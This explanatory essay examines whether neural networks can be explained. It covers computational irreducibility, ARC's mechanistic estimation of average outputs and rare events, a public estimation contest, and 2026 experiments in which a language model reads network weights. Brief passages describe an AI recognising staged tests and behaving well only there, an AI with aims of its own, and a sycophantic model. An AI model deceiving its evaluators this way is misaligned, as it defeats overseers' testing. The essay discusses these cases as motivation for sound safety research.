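Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, applies the idea to networks in Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*. He thinks a network resembles a market or an evolved organism because it came from a search for whatever works, rather than from anyone's design. Although researchers can measure everything inside it exactly, he expects some of it to have no rational explanation. He thinks engineers will make networks "fairly predictable, maybe even very predictable", but possibly never perfectly so. He wants regulators to stop expecting perfect explanations.

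Ball relies partly on Wolfram's 2024 essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, which describes experiments with very simple trainable systems. Their inner workings looked extremely complicated even when the task was easy. Wolfram compares training to building a wall from stones that happen to be lying around, so that the only explanation for the wall's pattern is which stones were there. He concludes that we can trace every step of a trained system but should not expect a "global human-level explanation" of it, and that a system restricted to understandable methods would lose much of its power. If he is right, full access leaves another tradeoff, between what a network can do and how well anyone can understand it.

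There is little evidence for this. Wolfram writes that training ends up using processes that "we can expect to be" irreducible, but he is guessing from how they look. A likely counterexample to his general claim is a network trained on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the published explanation of this network a plausible match for what it does at each stage.

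It is unclear whether Wolfram's definition of irreducibility fits a forward pass. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, call the definition somewhat loose because it is often unclear how to compare running times on different machines. They do find it clear that no computation of finite size can predict how an irreducible system behaves as the number of steps grows without limit. A forward pass stops after a fixed number of steps, so a language model that keeps writing and reading its own text is a better candidate for irreducibility.

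*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) gives a reason to expect irreducibility in anything that has learned to compute. It argues that if the system could be simulated with less computation, it would already have learned to use that method itself. For example, a system that had to work out the currents in a network of resistors would use Ohm's law rather than follow every electron. This may be true of brains, which use energy for every signal. It fits artificial networks less well, because programmers usually fix the number of units before training, and a forward pass then takes the same amount of computation however simple a method the training finds. A network with 1,000 hidden units trained on the two-digit task, which needs only two hidden units, would use about 500 times as much computation as necessary on each run, and ordinary training would not reduce that.

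### Predicting less than everything

The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld give the best reply to Wolfram. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, they accept that irreducible systems exist but object that his conclusion assumes people want infinitely precise predictions. People usually want much less precision. For example, an engineer who needs the pressure of a gas doesn't need the position of each molecule.

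They tested this on the 256 simple automata by *coarse-graining* them, which means grouping neighbouring cells into blocks and recording only one fact about each block. The new description is useful if the blocks follow a rule of their own, so that grouping the cells and then running that rule gives exactly the same result as running the original system and then grouping the cells.

Rule 146 is a good example because its patterns look random. A cell becomes black if all three cells are black, or if exactly one neighbour is black and the cell itself is white. Checking the possibilities shows that three black cells in a row can only come from five black cells in a row one step earlier. Those five must come from seven, and the seven from nine. If we divide the row into blocks of three and call a block black only when all its cells are, then after three steps a block is black exactly when it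 and both neighbouring blocks were black at the start. The blocks therefore follow rule 128, which has the easy shortcut. So we can tell at once how long a wide black stretch will last, even though we have to run rule 146 to find the colour of a particular cell.

The blocks discard information that affects the individual cells. Changing one cell in a block that is not fully black can change a growing area of the fine pattern, but if the block still isn't fully black after the change, the coarse pattern stays the same.

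Israeli and Goldenfeld managed to coarse-grain 240 of the 256 rules. They failed on the other 16, including rule 30, and could not tell whether the cause was a lack of computing power or something deeper, though in the longer paper they suspected computing power. However, they had no proof that rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 they knew to be proven irreducible, and they coarse-grained it to rule 0, which turns everything white. This works because rule 110 never produces the sequence white, black, white, black, white, so if a block counts as black only when it contains that sequence, every block is white after the start. The prediction is correct but almost useless, as they acknowledge with the words "however trivial".

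Later writers have sometimes drawn broader conclusions from this result. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) cites rule 110 as a case that became "a much simpler predictable system", and concludes that a predictive theory may depend only on finding the right level of description. The general lesson seems right, but rule 110 is weak support for it. Israeli and Goldenfeld constructed another automaton that supports it better. Each cell carries a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. The letters make the whole system irreducible, but the digits alone are easy to predict. The example is contrived, but it proves that an irreducible system can still allow shortcuts to answering some nontrivial questions.

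Many questions about networks are also coarse. The answers about Richard Feynman varied in wording, but someone who only wanted to know which state he was born in would have got New York every time. A safety team checking whether an answer contains instructions for a weapon doesn't much care how it is worded. Whether such questions have shortcuts depends on the network and the question. Wolfram agrees that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", but doubts whether the pockets in a trained network have anything to do with what we want to know. Only research on actual networks can settle that, and irreducibility is no reason to abandon the search in advance.

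### Is the copy an explanation?

Someone might defend the argument by claiming that the copy both predicts and explains the network, because it contains every step from input to output.

This confusion is older than trained networks. In 1945 Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener, the founders of cybernetics, joked that the best material model of a cat is "another, or preferably the same" cat, as quoted in BioMed Central's *how to model a cat and how not* (2014). A material model is a physical stand-in, as opposed to a set of equations. According to Today in Science History, their paper also calls models "a central necessity of scientific procedure", so the joke wasn't a dismissal of models. A second cat would be an excellent model for predicting what a drug will do to the first, but it wouldn't help explain how cats land on their feet, because the second cat's landing would need the same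 explanation.

Podnieks (2018), in *Philosophy of Modeling*, suggests that a model's only function is to replace its target, but that people replace targets for different purposes. On this view, a copied network is a perfect replacement for getting outputs but a poor one for understanding them.

Jorge Luis Borges made a similar point about maps. In a one-paragraph story from 1946, the cartographers of an empire become so exact that they draw a map as large as the empire itself. Later generations find it useless and let it decay. The comparison with networks is imperfect, because a copied network takes up little room and researchers can experiment on it by running it, altering it and running it again, which nobody can do with a map. But researchers do those experiments on the copy because they are still looking for an explanation.

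Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the *straightforward explanation* of an output as the complete record of the computation that produced it. For example, when both digits given to the toy network that counts ones are 1, their sum is 2, so one hidden unit gives 2. The other hidden unit subtracts 1 from the sum and gives 1. The output is 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. The record of these steps is a formal proof that the network outputs 0 for this input.

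In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) ask whether such a record is a good explanation. They set four conditions for a valid explanation in *mechanistic interpretability*, the field that tries to explain networks by their internal parts. The explanation must be about the network itself, not the larger program around it. It must also refer to things that really exist in the network, follow the chain of causes without gaps, and make predictions that a test could prove wrong. The record meets all four conditions, but they still don't consider it a good explanation, because it is as complicated as the network, predicts nothing new, and handles every input separately, so the record for 11 contains no information about what the network does with 10.

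The lack of compression is easier to see in a large network than in a toy one. A network with 7.6 billion weights does roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight to produce one token. Reading a record of these operations at one per second would take about 480 years and explain only that token. By contrast, the sentence "it counts the ones and subtracts 2 if there are two" covers every input to the toy network.

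If the full record counted as the real explanation, and our inability to take it in were our own problem, every network would come with a perfect explanation and nobody would understand any network better. The word "explanation" would then be useless for the present question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi avoid this by distinguishing valid explanations from good ones. They acknowledge that shortness alone is not enough either. A zip file is a compressed document, but people can't understand the document by reading the zip file. A good explanation has to be short in a way that people can use, and researchers can measure how short it can be.

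### Letting the network predict and a simple model explain

In its strongest form, the argument uses the network to predict and a separate, much simpler model to explain. Whoever builds the simple model can leave out anything that obscures the main idea, as Kimura left out nearly everything about real genes. When Levins gave up precision to make a pattern clear, his model could no longer give exact forecasts, but anyone with a copy of the network can still get them by running it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a similar division among people, writing that most machine-learning researchers are in "the prediction business", while those who interpret networks are in "the explanation business".

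This advantage is real but not unique to networks. Chirimuuta's neuroscientists could also have used the trained decoder to move the cursor and the older model of preferred directions to explain the motor cortex, but that would not have removed her tradeoff. A simple model of a retinal cell that fails on photographs doesn't explain how the cell responds to photographs, even if another model predicts those responses. Likewise, if a simple model of a network gives the wrong output for half the inputs, it doesn't explain what the network does on that half, even though the copy gets them all right.

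A more basic objection is that nobody can test an explanation that makes no predictions. Suppose a researcher says that a chatbot refuses certain requests because it has a concept of harm. If this implies nothing about which requests it will refuse, or about what would happen if someone altered the network, then no observation could count against it. This is why Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a valid explanation to make testable predictions. An explanation without them would be worse than the 480-year record, which is at least valid.

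A defender of the argument can reply that explanations of a network are very easy to test, because researchers can copy the network exactly and rerun it with little effort. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that researchers can also change any part of a network at any point in a run. An ecologist may wait years for one test of an explanation, while someone with a copied network can run thousands in an afternoon.

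The two toy networks show how such a test works. Suppose someone claims that both networks count the ones and subtract 2 if there are two. Ordinary runs cannot refute this, because both networks give the same outputs. But the claim also implies that a network without the unit responsible for the subtraction should output the plain count, which is 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. Setting the second hidden unit to zero in the network that does count gives those outputs. In the other network, it gives 0, 0, 1 and 0, and setting the first unit to zero instead gives 0, 1, 0 and 0. Neither result matches the count, so a few runs are enough to show that the claim is false of that network.

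The problem also arises outside toy examples. He and colleagues compared a network in which the input reaches the output through all the other units with one in which it follows a single chain. They proved that if experimenters only set the input and read the output after a certain delay, no number of trials can establish that they have the more interconnected network.

The reply that testing is easy succeeds, but accepting it means giving up part of the original argument. A test compares an explanation's predictions with what the network does, so the explanation has to predict something. It doesn't have to predict every output or be precise. Like Levins's inequalities, it might predict only that one quantity will rise when another does. But if it predicts badly where it is supposed to apply, it is a bad explanation, even if the copy predicts perfectly.

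People also have a practical reason to want explanations that predict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi imagine an AI that recommends a stock. Its past success is some reason to trust it, but an investor would rather know what about the company makes the stock a good purchase, especially if the AI might have aims of its own. The reasons would help the investor judge whether the advice will still be good when conditions change. Similarly, people want to know how a network works partly to judge what it will do on inputs nobody has run. Having a perfect copy leaves that question open, and explanations that predicted nothing would not help answer it.

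The argument therefore supports only the claim that nobody has to complicate an explanation just to get the exact output for an input they already have, not the claim that nothing is traded. The copy supplies that output, and Levins's ecologists had no such copy. But an explanation still has to be simple enough to follow and accurate enough to pass tests, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect these aims to conflict in some cases. How much inaccuracy is acceptable depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a guarantee that a network is safe can tolerate much less inaccuracy than someone who wants a rough idea of how it works.

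## Predicting a network's behaviour without running it

To estimate a network's average behaviour, or how often it does something rare, people usually run it on many random inputs and average the results. This gives a *sampling estimate*. A *mechanistic estimate* is an average deduced from the weights without relying on sampled runs. Computational irreducibility need not prevent this deduction, because an average leaves out most of the detail of individual runs. The deduction is easy and exact for a single neuron. Researchers have to approximate for larger networks, and for some networks their approximations are much more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation.

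### One neuron

Suppose a unit with weights 3 and 4 outputs max(0, 3x + 4y), where x and y are independent and each follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. We want the unit's average output.

A weighted sum of independent normal variables is also normal, and its variance here is 3² + 4² = 25, so the total 3x + 4y has a standard deviation of 5. The unit turns the negative half of this bell curve into zeros and leaves the positive half alone. Integrating over the positive half gives the average output:

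5/√(2π) ≈ 1.995

To estimate the same number by sampling, we would draw pairs of inputs, run the unit on each pair and average the outputs. The typical error of this average, its *standard error*, is the standard deviation of one output divided by the square root of the number of runs. The average squared output is 25/2 = 12.5, so the variance of an output is 12.5 − 1.995² ≈ 8.52. A standard error of 0.01 therefore takes 8.52/0.01² ≈ 85,000 runs. Each further decimal place takes 100 times as many runs, whereas the formula gives the number to any precision.

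### Why a second layer forces an approximation

The same formula works for every unit in the first hidden layer. If the network's output is a weighted sum of those units, its average is the same weighted sum of their averages, so the calculation is still exact. It stops being exact when a second hidden layer applies the same function, max(0, z), which researchers call *ReLU* (rectified linear unit).

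Consider a network whose first layer computes a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, y), and whose second layer computes max(0, a − b). The difference a − b has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.826, but it isn't normally distributed, partly because it is exactly zero a quarter of the time, when x and y are both negative. Treating it as normal gives an average output of 0.826/√(2π) ≈ 0.329, which is 17% higher than the true average of 1/(2√π) ≈ 0.282.

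We can find the true average here by working through the four combinations of a and b being zero or positive. A layer of 256 units has 2^256 such combinations, so nobody can do this for a realistic network. However, treating the totals as normal becomes more accurate in a large layer. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many small, nearly independent contributions is close to normal, whatever the distribution of each one. The approximation is poor in the example because the sum has only two terms.

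### Cumulant propagation

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, turned this idea into an algorithm whose accuracy they can prove. They work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety. They study *multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs), networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The *width* n is the number of units in each layer, and the *depth* L is the number of hidden layers. The weights are random, as they are before training, and the inputs are standard normal. The algorithm receives the weights of one particular network and estimates its average output over these inputs, not the average over all random networks.

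It does this by keeping track of *cumulants*, numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means of the units. The second-order ones are their variances and their covariances, which measure how far two units rise and fall together. Third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness, in one unit or in three jointly, and fourth-order ones include a measure of how heavy the tails are. For a normal distribution every cumulant from the third order up is zero, so the higher cumulants measure how far a distribution is from normal. The user chooses a highest order, K, and the algorithm proceeds as follows:

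1. It starts with the cumulants of the inputs. Their means are 0, their variances are 1, and everything else is 0.
2. It works out what multiplying by the weights does to the cumulants. Each new mean is a weighted sum of the old means, and each new variance or covariance uses the weights twice, which is how 3 and 4 gave 25. This step adds no error of its own.
3. It estimates what ReLU does to the cumulants. With K = 2, it treats each unit's total as normal and calculates the mean and variance of the output by integrals like the one for the single neuron. It multiplies the covariance of two different units by the probability that each is above zero. If both totals have mean 0, for example, a covariance of 0.08 becomes 0.08 × ½ × ½ = 0.02.
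4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for each layer, and reports the means it has at the end.

The approximation is in step 3. The algorithm drops every cumulant above order K, except for one summary number that it keeps when K is odd. It also drops the smaller terms in the formula for the cumulants it keeps. For example, the full formula for a covariance also has terms in the square, cube and higher powers of the old covariance. The covariance between two different units is typically about 1/√n at width n, so at width 256 it is about 0.06 and its square is about 0.004. But a unit's covariance with itself is its variance, which does not shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues therefore separately handle cumulants in which the same unit appears more than once. When they removed both this separate handling and the extra summary number, widening the network no longer reduced the error.

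Raising K makes the account of each layer more detailed. In the two-unit example, the third cumulant of a − b is zero because its distribution is symmetric, but the fourth is not zero. Correcting for the fourth cumulant lowers the estimate from 0.329 to about 0.313, which closes roughly a third of the gap to the true value.

### How much computation it saves

One run of a network of width n takes about n² multiplications per layer. In the networks that Wu and colleagues study, an output has a variance of about 1, so a sampling estimate needs 1/ε² runs, or about n²/ε² operations, to reach a mean squared error of ε². They proved that the fastest version of their algorithm reaches the same error in about n/ε² operations, which is n times fewer.

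When K = 2, the algorithm updates all the covariances by multiplying n-by-n matrices, which takes about n³ operations per layer, as much as n runs of the network. Its mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/n², and sampling would need about n² runs to match that. Ignoring constant factors, at width 256 the algorithm uses as much computation as 256 runs and is as accurate as sampling with about 65,000 runs.

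The theorem applies to the average error over random weights, and it assumes that the depth stays fixed as the width n grows. The requested error must shrink at least as fast as 1/n², but not faster than every power of 1/n. The proof also requires a polynomial activation function, which excludes ReLU, although Wu and colleagues believe that more work would extend it to ReLU. Because the theorem leaves out constant factors, it guarantees nothing about a network of any given width.

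They therefore tested the algorithm on ReLU networks of width 256, treating the result of about 17 billion sampled runs per network as the true answer. With 4 hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and were typically 10 to 100 times more efficient, sometimes more. With 2 hidden layers, they were about 1,000 times more efficient. With 8, the algorithm became worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the algorithm is often slower than sampling, according to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, because its programmers did not seriously try to optimise it for the hardware.

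### Depth, and a public contest

Adding layers does not increase the error of a sampling estimate, since every sampled run goes through the real network. Cumulant propagation computes each layer's cumulants from the approximate cumulants of the layer before, so its errors build up with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its mean squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)^K, and their measurements roughly agree.

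In May 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge to find better methods. Contestants submitted programs that receive the weights of a random ReLU network and estimate the average activation of each unit in its last layer. AIcrowd ranked the programs by their squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget they used. The rules allowed sampling, but ARC wrote that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid it entirely.

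The first phase, which used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, went against that expectation. The best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of the published entries, explains why cumulant methods did badly. In networks with these random weights, an error in the estimated means stays the same size from one layer to the next, so errors from all 32 layers accumulate. The gain from the organisers' third-order method fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32, and the fourth-order method ran out of memory.

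The survey covers only contestants who chose to publish, and the leaders had not. In a later update, *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that a rescore removed the top two entries, whose accuracy no published technique could explain. The published entry with the smallest error combined both approaches. It used a quick calculation from the weights to sort units into those that are almost always zero, those that are almost always positive, and those near the threshold. It then used formulas for the first two groups and sampled runs for the units near the threshold.

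For the second phase, the organisers made the networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep to give cumulant methods a better chance. This makes L/n eight times smaller, so if the conjecture is right, the error bound for K = 3 becomes 8³ = 512 times smaller. Cumulant methods became much more competitive. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo describes a third-order method that treats the fourth order roughly. It ranked about tenth in September and scored about 200 times better than sampling. Those were interim public standings, and the organisers planned to decide the prizes by rerunning the final programs on new networks.

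The two phases suggest that neither approach is better in general, even for random networks. The published mechanistic methods did worse than sampling at 32 layers and width 256, but much better at 16 layers and width 1,024. Wu and colleagues leave open whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as depth grows without limit.

### Rare events

Sampling is least efficient when the event is rare. The neuron with weights 3 and 4 gives an output above 25 only when its total is more than five standard deviations above the mean. The formula for the bell curve shows that this happens about once in 3.5 million runs. Estimating that probability to within 10% by sampling would take about 350 million runs.

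Wu and colleagues tested their method on such probabilities by replacing the last activation function of their networks with one that outputs 1 if the total is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. They gave the method about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs. For events with a probability of about one in 570,000, its typical error was under 30% of the probability. 5,695 sampled runs almost always include no such event, so the sampling estimate is zero. When they do include one, the estimate is about 100 times too high. The method remained better than all the alternatives they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than one in 5,695.

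Like a mechanistic estimate, *importance sampling* can do better than plain sampling. We run the network on inputs that are more likely to cause the event, then correct for having chosen them. For the single neuron, we could draw x from a bell curve centred on 3 and y from one centred on 4. The average total is then 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 25, so about half of the runs exceed 25. We would give each of these runs a small weight based on how much less likely its inputs were under the original distribution.

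Wu and colleagues build on the earlier *Estimating the probabilities of rare outputs in language models* (2025), in which Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared two methods on small trained language models. One was importance sampling, which uses a network's internals to decide which inputs to run it on. The other extrapolates from the usual range of the network's activations. Both beat plain sampling, but importance sampling did best, so the best method on these trained networks still involved running them.

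Importance sampling needs a way to find inputs that cause the event. ARC worries about cases where this is hard, such as when a capable AI system recognises a staged test and behaves well in it, so it wants estimates that do not depend on seeing the bad behaviour.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how knowing a network's structure could help. Suppose a program raises an alarm about a network's output only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and someone who has studied the system knows the conditions are independent. The probability of an alarm is then about 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by waiting for alarms would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them would take roughly 3 million.

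The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, each would still hold for one input in a million, but the alarm would also go off for one input in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion. Three million runs would not reliably reveal the mistake, because the conditions may occur only a handful of times. We therefore have to justify the claim of independence by understanding how the system works.

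ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that, roughly, every type of network has a mechanistic estimator that is at least as accurate as sampling for the same computing time, when given a suitable explanation of the network. Under the conjecture, such an explanation always exists and is no longer than some fixed multiple of the network's own description.

Stated like this, the principle has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC closes it by requiring the estimator, once given the explanation, to answer questions chosen at random from a large family. A short explanation cannot list all the answers, so it has to contain information from which the estimator can work them out.

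ARC believes the principle because it thinks a surprising average must have a cause. Take three random bits, x, y and z, and a circuit that outputs 1 if x and y are both 1 and y and z are both 1. Each pair is both 1 a quarter of the time, so a naive estimate of the circuit's average output is ¼ × ¼ = 1/16. The circuit outputs 1 whenever all three bits are 1, so the true average is 1/8. The naive estimate is wrong because y appears in both pairs, and an explanation that includes this fact allows the estimator to correct it. If the average had no such cause and depended on many arbitrary details, the estimator could check as many of them as it had time for, as sampling does.

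The word "mechanistic" in the principle has no precise definition. In a June 2026 post, an ARC researcher describes the idea as never assuming that unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour. Suppose a network has 2^100 possible inputs and, without evidence about its structure, the default estimate of its average output is 0. Then 100 inputs are checked, and the output is 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2^100, almost 0, because the checks give evidence about only those 100 inputs. This caution makes sense if the network might behave differently when it is not being tested, but it makes the estimate depend heavily on a good explanation.

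### From random networks to trained ones

Random networks have little practical use, so the results matter mainly if they extend to trained ones. Cumulant propagation works on wide random networks because the neurons' summed inputs are nearly normally distributed, and low-order cumulants describe most of the deviation from normal. ARC expects some particular high-order cumulants to matter much more in trained networks.

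On the odd-or-even task, a method that tracks cumulants only up to the third order could estimate that a network is right half the time when it is always right. Whether a string of ten random binary digits has an odd number of ones depends on all ten digits, and knowing any nine gives no information about the answer. The connection between the digits and the correct answer therefore appears only in an eleventh-order cumulant, which involves all ten digits and the answer. The method would miss this cumulant and treat the answer as unrelated to the digits.

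Tracking every eleventh-order cumulant is impossible in a network of any substantial size. ARC plans to give the estimator advice about which ones matter and to update that advice at every step of training. It compares this to a proof by induction, in which the random network is the base case and the update is the inductive step, which nobody has yet worked out. In its "train and explain" conjecture, ARC proposes that the advice can be found in at most a fixed multiple of the training time.

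Full access to a finished network may not be enough without also watching it train. The ARC researcher notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that nobody can learn anything from its code, in a feasible amount of time, beyond what it outputs for each input. Reading the weights of a network scrambled this way would be no better than having black-box access. There is no evidence that ordinary training does this, but the possibility means that no method can be guaranteed to work on every network from the weights alone. ARC therefore wants to record a network's structure while it forms.

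The calculation also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, and nobody has one for the messages people send to a chatbot. ARC proposes to estimate the distribution of inputs from samples and then reason mechanistically about what the network does with them. It considers this safe because people's messages, unlike the weights, have not gone through training that might have made them look harmless. The researcher writes that ARC has spent very little time on the problem.

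Progress on trained networks has been limited so far. In 2025 ARC reported a partial solution for networks with a single, very wide hidden layer in which only the last set of weights is trained. Wu and colleagues used their estimates in place of sampled runs to train a small network to imitate a random one. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates become less reliable as the weights stop being random. The ARC researcher admits that they don't fully understand any non-trivial case of the general problem, identifying structure and passing it to an estimator, and says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

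Wu and colleagues call the general conjecture bold. It implies, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the strengths of the networks' strategies, without having them play. The results for wide random networks show that sampling is not always the best method, but they are weak evidence that the same is true of networks that have learned chess.

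### An explanation that nobody can read

If ARC succeeds, it will be possible to predict averages and rare failures from an account of how a network's parts work together. That account would fit the definition of an explanation used so far, and it would do something that the copy cannot do by itself. But ARC does not expect people to understand it. *Competing with sampling* says that the explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a human, so an algorithm would read it instead. ARC contrasts this with most other research on interpreting networks, which aims for a partial understanding that people can follow.

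Cumulant propagation is already like this. At width 256, there are 65,536 weights between two layers. With K = 2, the algorithm describes a single layer with 256 means and 32,896 variances and covariances. With K = 3, it adds about 2.8 million distinct third-order cumulants. The faster version stores these compactly, but still as a set of large tables. Levins's obstacle of meaning applies here too, because nobody could learn from reading the tables why the average output is what it is.

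It may be hard to shorten such a description without losing accuracy. In 504aldo's method, each layer adds its own departure from normality, which the program carries forward to the end. Skipping one layer's contribution made the error about four times larger. But 504aldo found that one number per layer could replace a large table of fourth-order information, by assuming that the table is proportional to the covariances. This roughly halved the error of a method that had left the table out, with almost no extra computation. Nobody knows why the proportionality holds, so this short rule improves the predictions without adding to anyone's understanding of the network.

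The contest rewards prediction and understanding separately. Its largest prizes go to the lowest scores. According to ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, another prize goes to the method that most improves understanding of the estimation problem, and for this prize ARC is less interested in finely tuned constants and opaque code. Even the winner of that prize would explain why an estimation method works on random networks in general, rather than what any one network does.

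If a developer learned from a mechanistic estimate that a network fails far more often than anyone had seen in testing, they could decide not to release it, even without knowing the cause. To repair the fault deliberately, they would want a cause that people can understand.

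## What reading the weights adds to running the network

*White-box access* means being able to read and change a network's weights and activations, which black-box access does not allow. Anyone with the weights can also run the network, so in principle white-box access is never worse. Sometimes it is clearly better. For example, only someone who looks inside the two toy networks for the odd-or-even task can tell them apart. But reading weights is hard work, and if people can answer most of their questions from outputs, developers could keep their weights secret without making their networks much harder to understand.

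In late 2026 several research groups used language models as investigators to test what reading the weights adds. This makes comparison easier because a language model can examine hundreds of networks and the researchers control exactly what it sees.

### Naming a game from its weights

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a list of the 17,253 weights of a small network that plays a computer game. Astra had no tools, so it could not run the network or any other code. It identified the game as Breakout with 99% confidence, and it also identified the other three games they tried. Takehi and colleagues call working directly on weights *weight-space programming*, a term that also covers editing networks and writing new ones.

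In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the test three times for each game, and Astra was right all 12 times. When they shuffled the weights, Astra did no better than chance, so its answers came from the weights.

The layout of these networks makes the task easier than it sounds. The input is a board of 10 by 10 squares with five numbers per square, and the prompt lists what each number stands for, such as the player's piece or an obstacle. Each of these 500 inputs feeds 32 hidden units, so 16,000 of the 17,253 weights connect a labelled square directly to a unit. During training, a weight stays close to its small starting value if nothing ever appears on its square. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) used three lines of code to turn these weights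 into a heatmap, and Breakout's paddle shows up as a stripe along the bottom row.

Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three games of their own. In one, based on Whac-A-Mole, moles pop up in nine holes, and the player walks to a mole and hits it by doing nothing for a turn. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three attempts, but it incorrectly described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it. The mistake is partly excusable because the weights determine when the network chooses to do nothing but not what that does to a mole, which is a rule of the game.

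Takehi and colleagues asked Astra a harder question about two versions of Gemma 3 270M, a language model with 270 million weights. Astra had to identify which one was *sycophantic*, meaning inclined to flatter users and agree with them. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports that Astra failed in all four attempts from the weights alone. Takehi and colleagues then let Astra see attention patterns for texts it chose. These patterns are activations that show how much the model draws on each earlier word when it processes a later one. With them, Astra picked the right version in all three pairs it was given. Guessing would do that one time in eight, so this is weak evidence that running the model helped where reading its weights did not.

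In Takehi and colleagues' most publicised result, Astra changed 0.016% of the weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with 800 million weights, and the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, objects that their summary suggests Astra did this just by looking at the weights. In fact, Astra wrote Python programs and could run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems. It worked from raw weights without tools only on much smaller networks, with 17,000 to 172,000 weights. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, also thinks that working from raw weights alone and working with tools should be treated as separate abilities.

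The edit was less novel than the headline implied. The Qwen model often got stuck repeating itself, and Astra compared short texts with and without repetition to find a direction in the activations associated with this looping. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu et al., 2026) shows that the edit is equivalent to a form of *activation steering*, an existing technique that pushes a model's activations along a chosen direction. Astra still needed white-box access to make the edit. But to find out what the weights add to an explanation, researchers have to separate what they learn from seeing the weights from what they learn by calculating with them or running the network.

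### Clinical networks with and without their weights

Liu and Yang (2026) separated these conditions in *Computation, not weight access*. They simulated 20,000 patients with a bleed around the brain and trained networks to predict which would die within a month. Each patient had ten clinical characteristics, such as age, and ten invented laboratory values between 0 and 10. The laboratory values had no medical meaning, so an investigator could not guess their effects from medical knowledge.

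Liu and Yang planted either one relationship or none in the simulated data. With a *threshold*, the risk of death began to rise once the third laboratory value passed 6. With an *interaction*, the risk rose only if the fifth and eighth values were both above about 5, and the odds of death were then up to five times higher. For some networks, the planted relationship was half as strong.

Astra had to explain what each network computes and write a *surrogate*, a simpler model to stand in for the network. Liu and Yang counted a relationship as recovered if the surrogate gave it the right direction and at least half the strength it had in the network. They compared three kinds of access:

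- Astra saw the weights in its prompt and had no tools.
- Astra had a calculator, a tool for running Python code, which held the weights and could also run the network.
- Astra had the same calculator, but it gave only the network's predictions.

The table shows how often Astra recovered the planted relationship. A dash means that Liu and Yang did not test that combination.

| Weights in the network | Weights, no tools | Calculator with weights | Calculator with predictions only |
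|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | – |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | – | – |
| 2,817 | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 11,009 | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| 38,401 | – | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

With the calculator, Astra recovered the relationship in all 39 runs and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks without one. Its surrogates were as accurate with only predictions as with the weights.

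Without tools, Astra could not do enough arithmetic for the larger networks. In the runs that failed, it calculated how the output changes with each input around one typical patient and applied the same slopes to everyone. The resulting formula adds up a separate effect for each input, so it cannot contain an interaction. On small networks, Astra followed the calculation rather than recognising a familiar pattern of numbers. When Liu and Yang reordered the hidden units in two networks and reversed the signs of half of them, which changed the weights but not the outputs, Astra found the same relationships at the same strengths.

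Predictions were enough because four queries can reveal an interaction between two inputs. These networks output the logarithm of the odds of death. Suppose the output is −2 when the fifth and eighth laboratory values are both low, −2 when either one alone is high, and −0.4 when both are high. If the two values acted separately, the last output would also be −2, so the interaction adds 1.6. The largest networks have 20 inputs, which make 190 pairs, so checking every pair takes only 760 queries.

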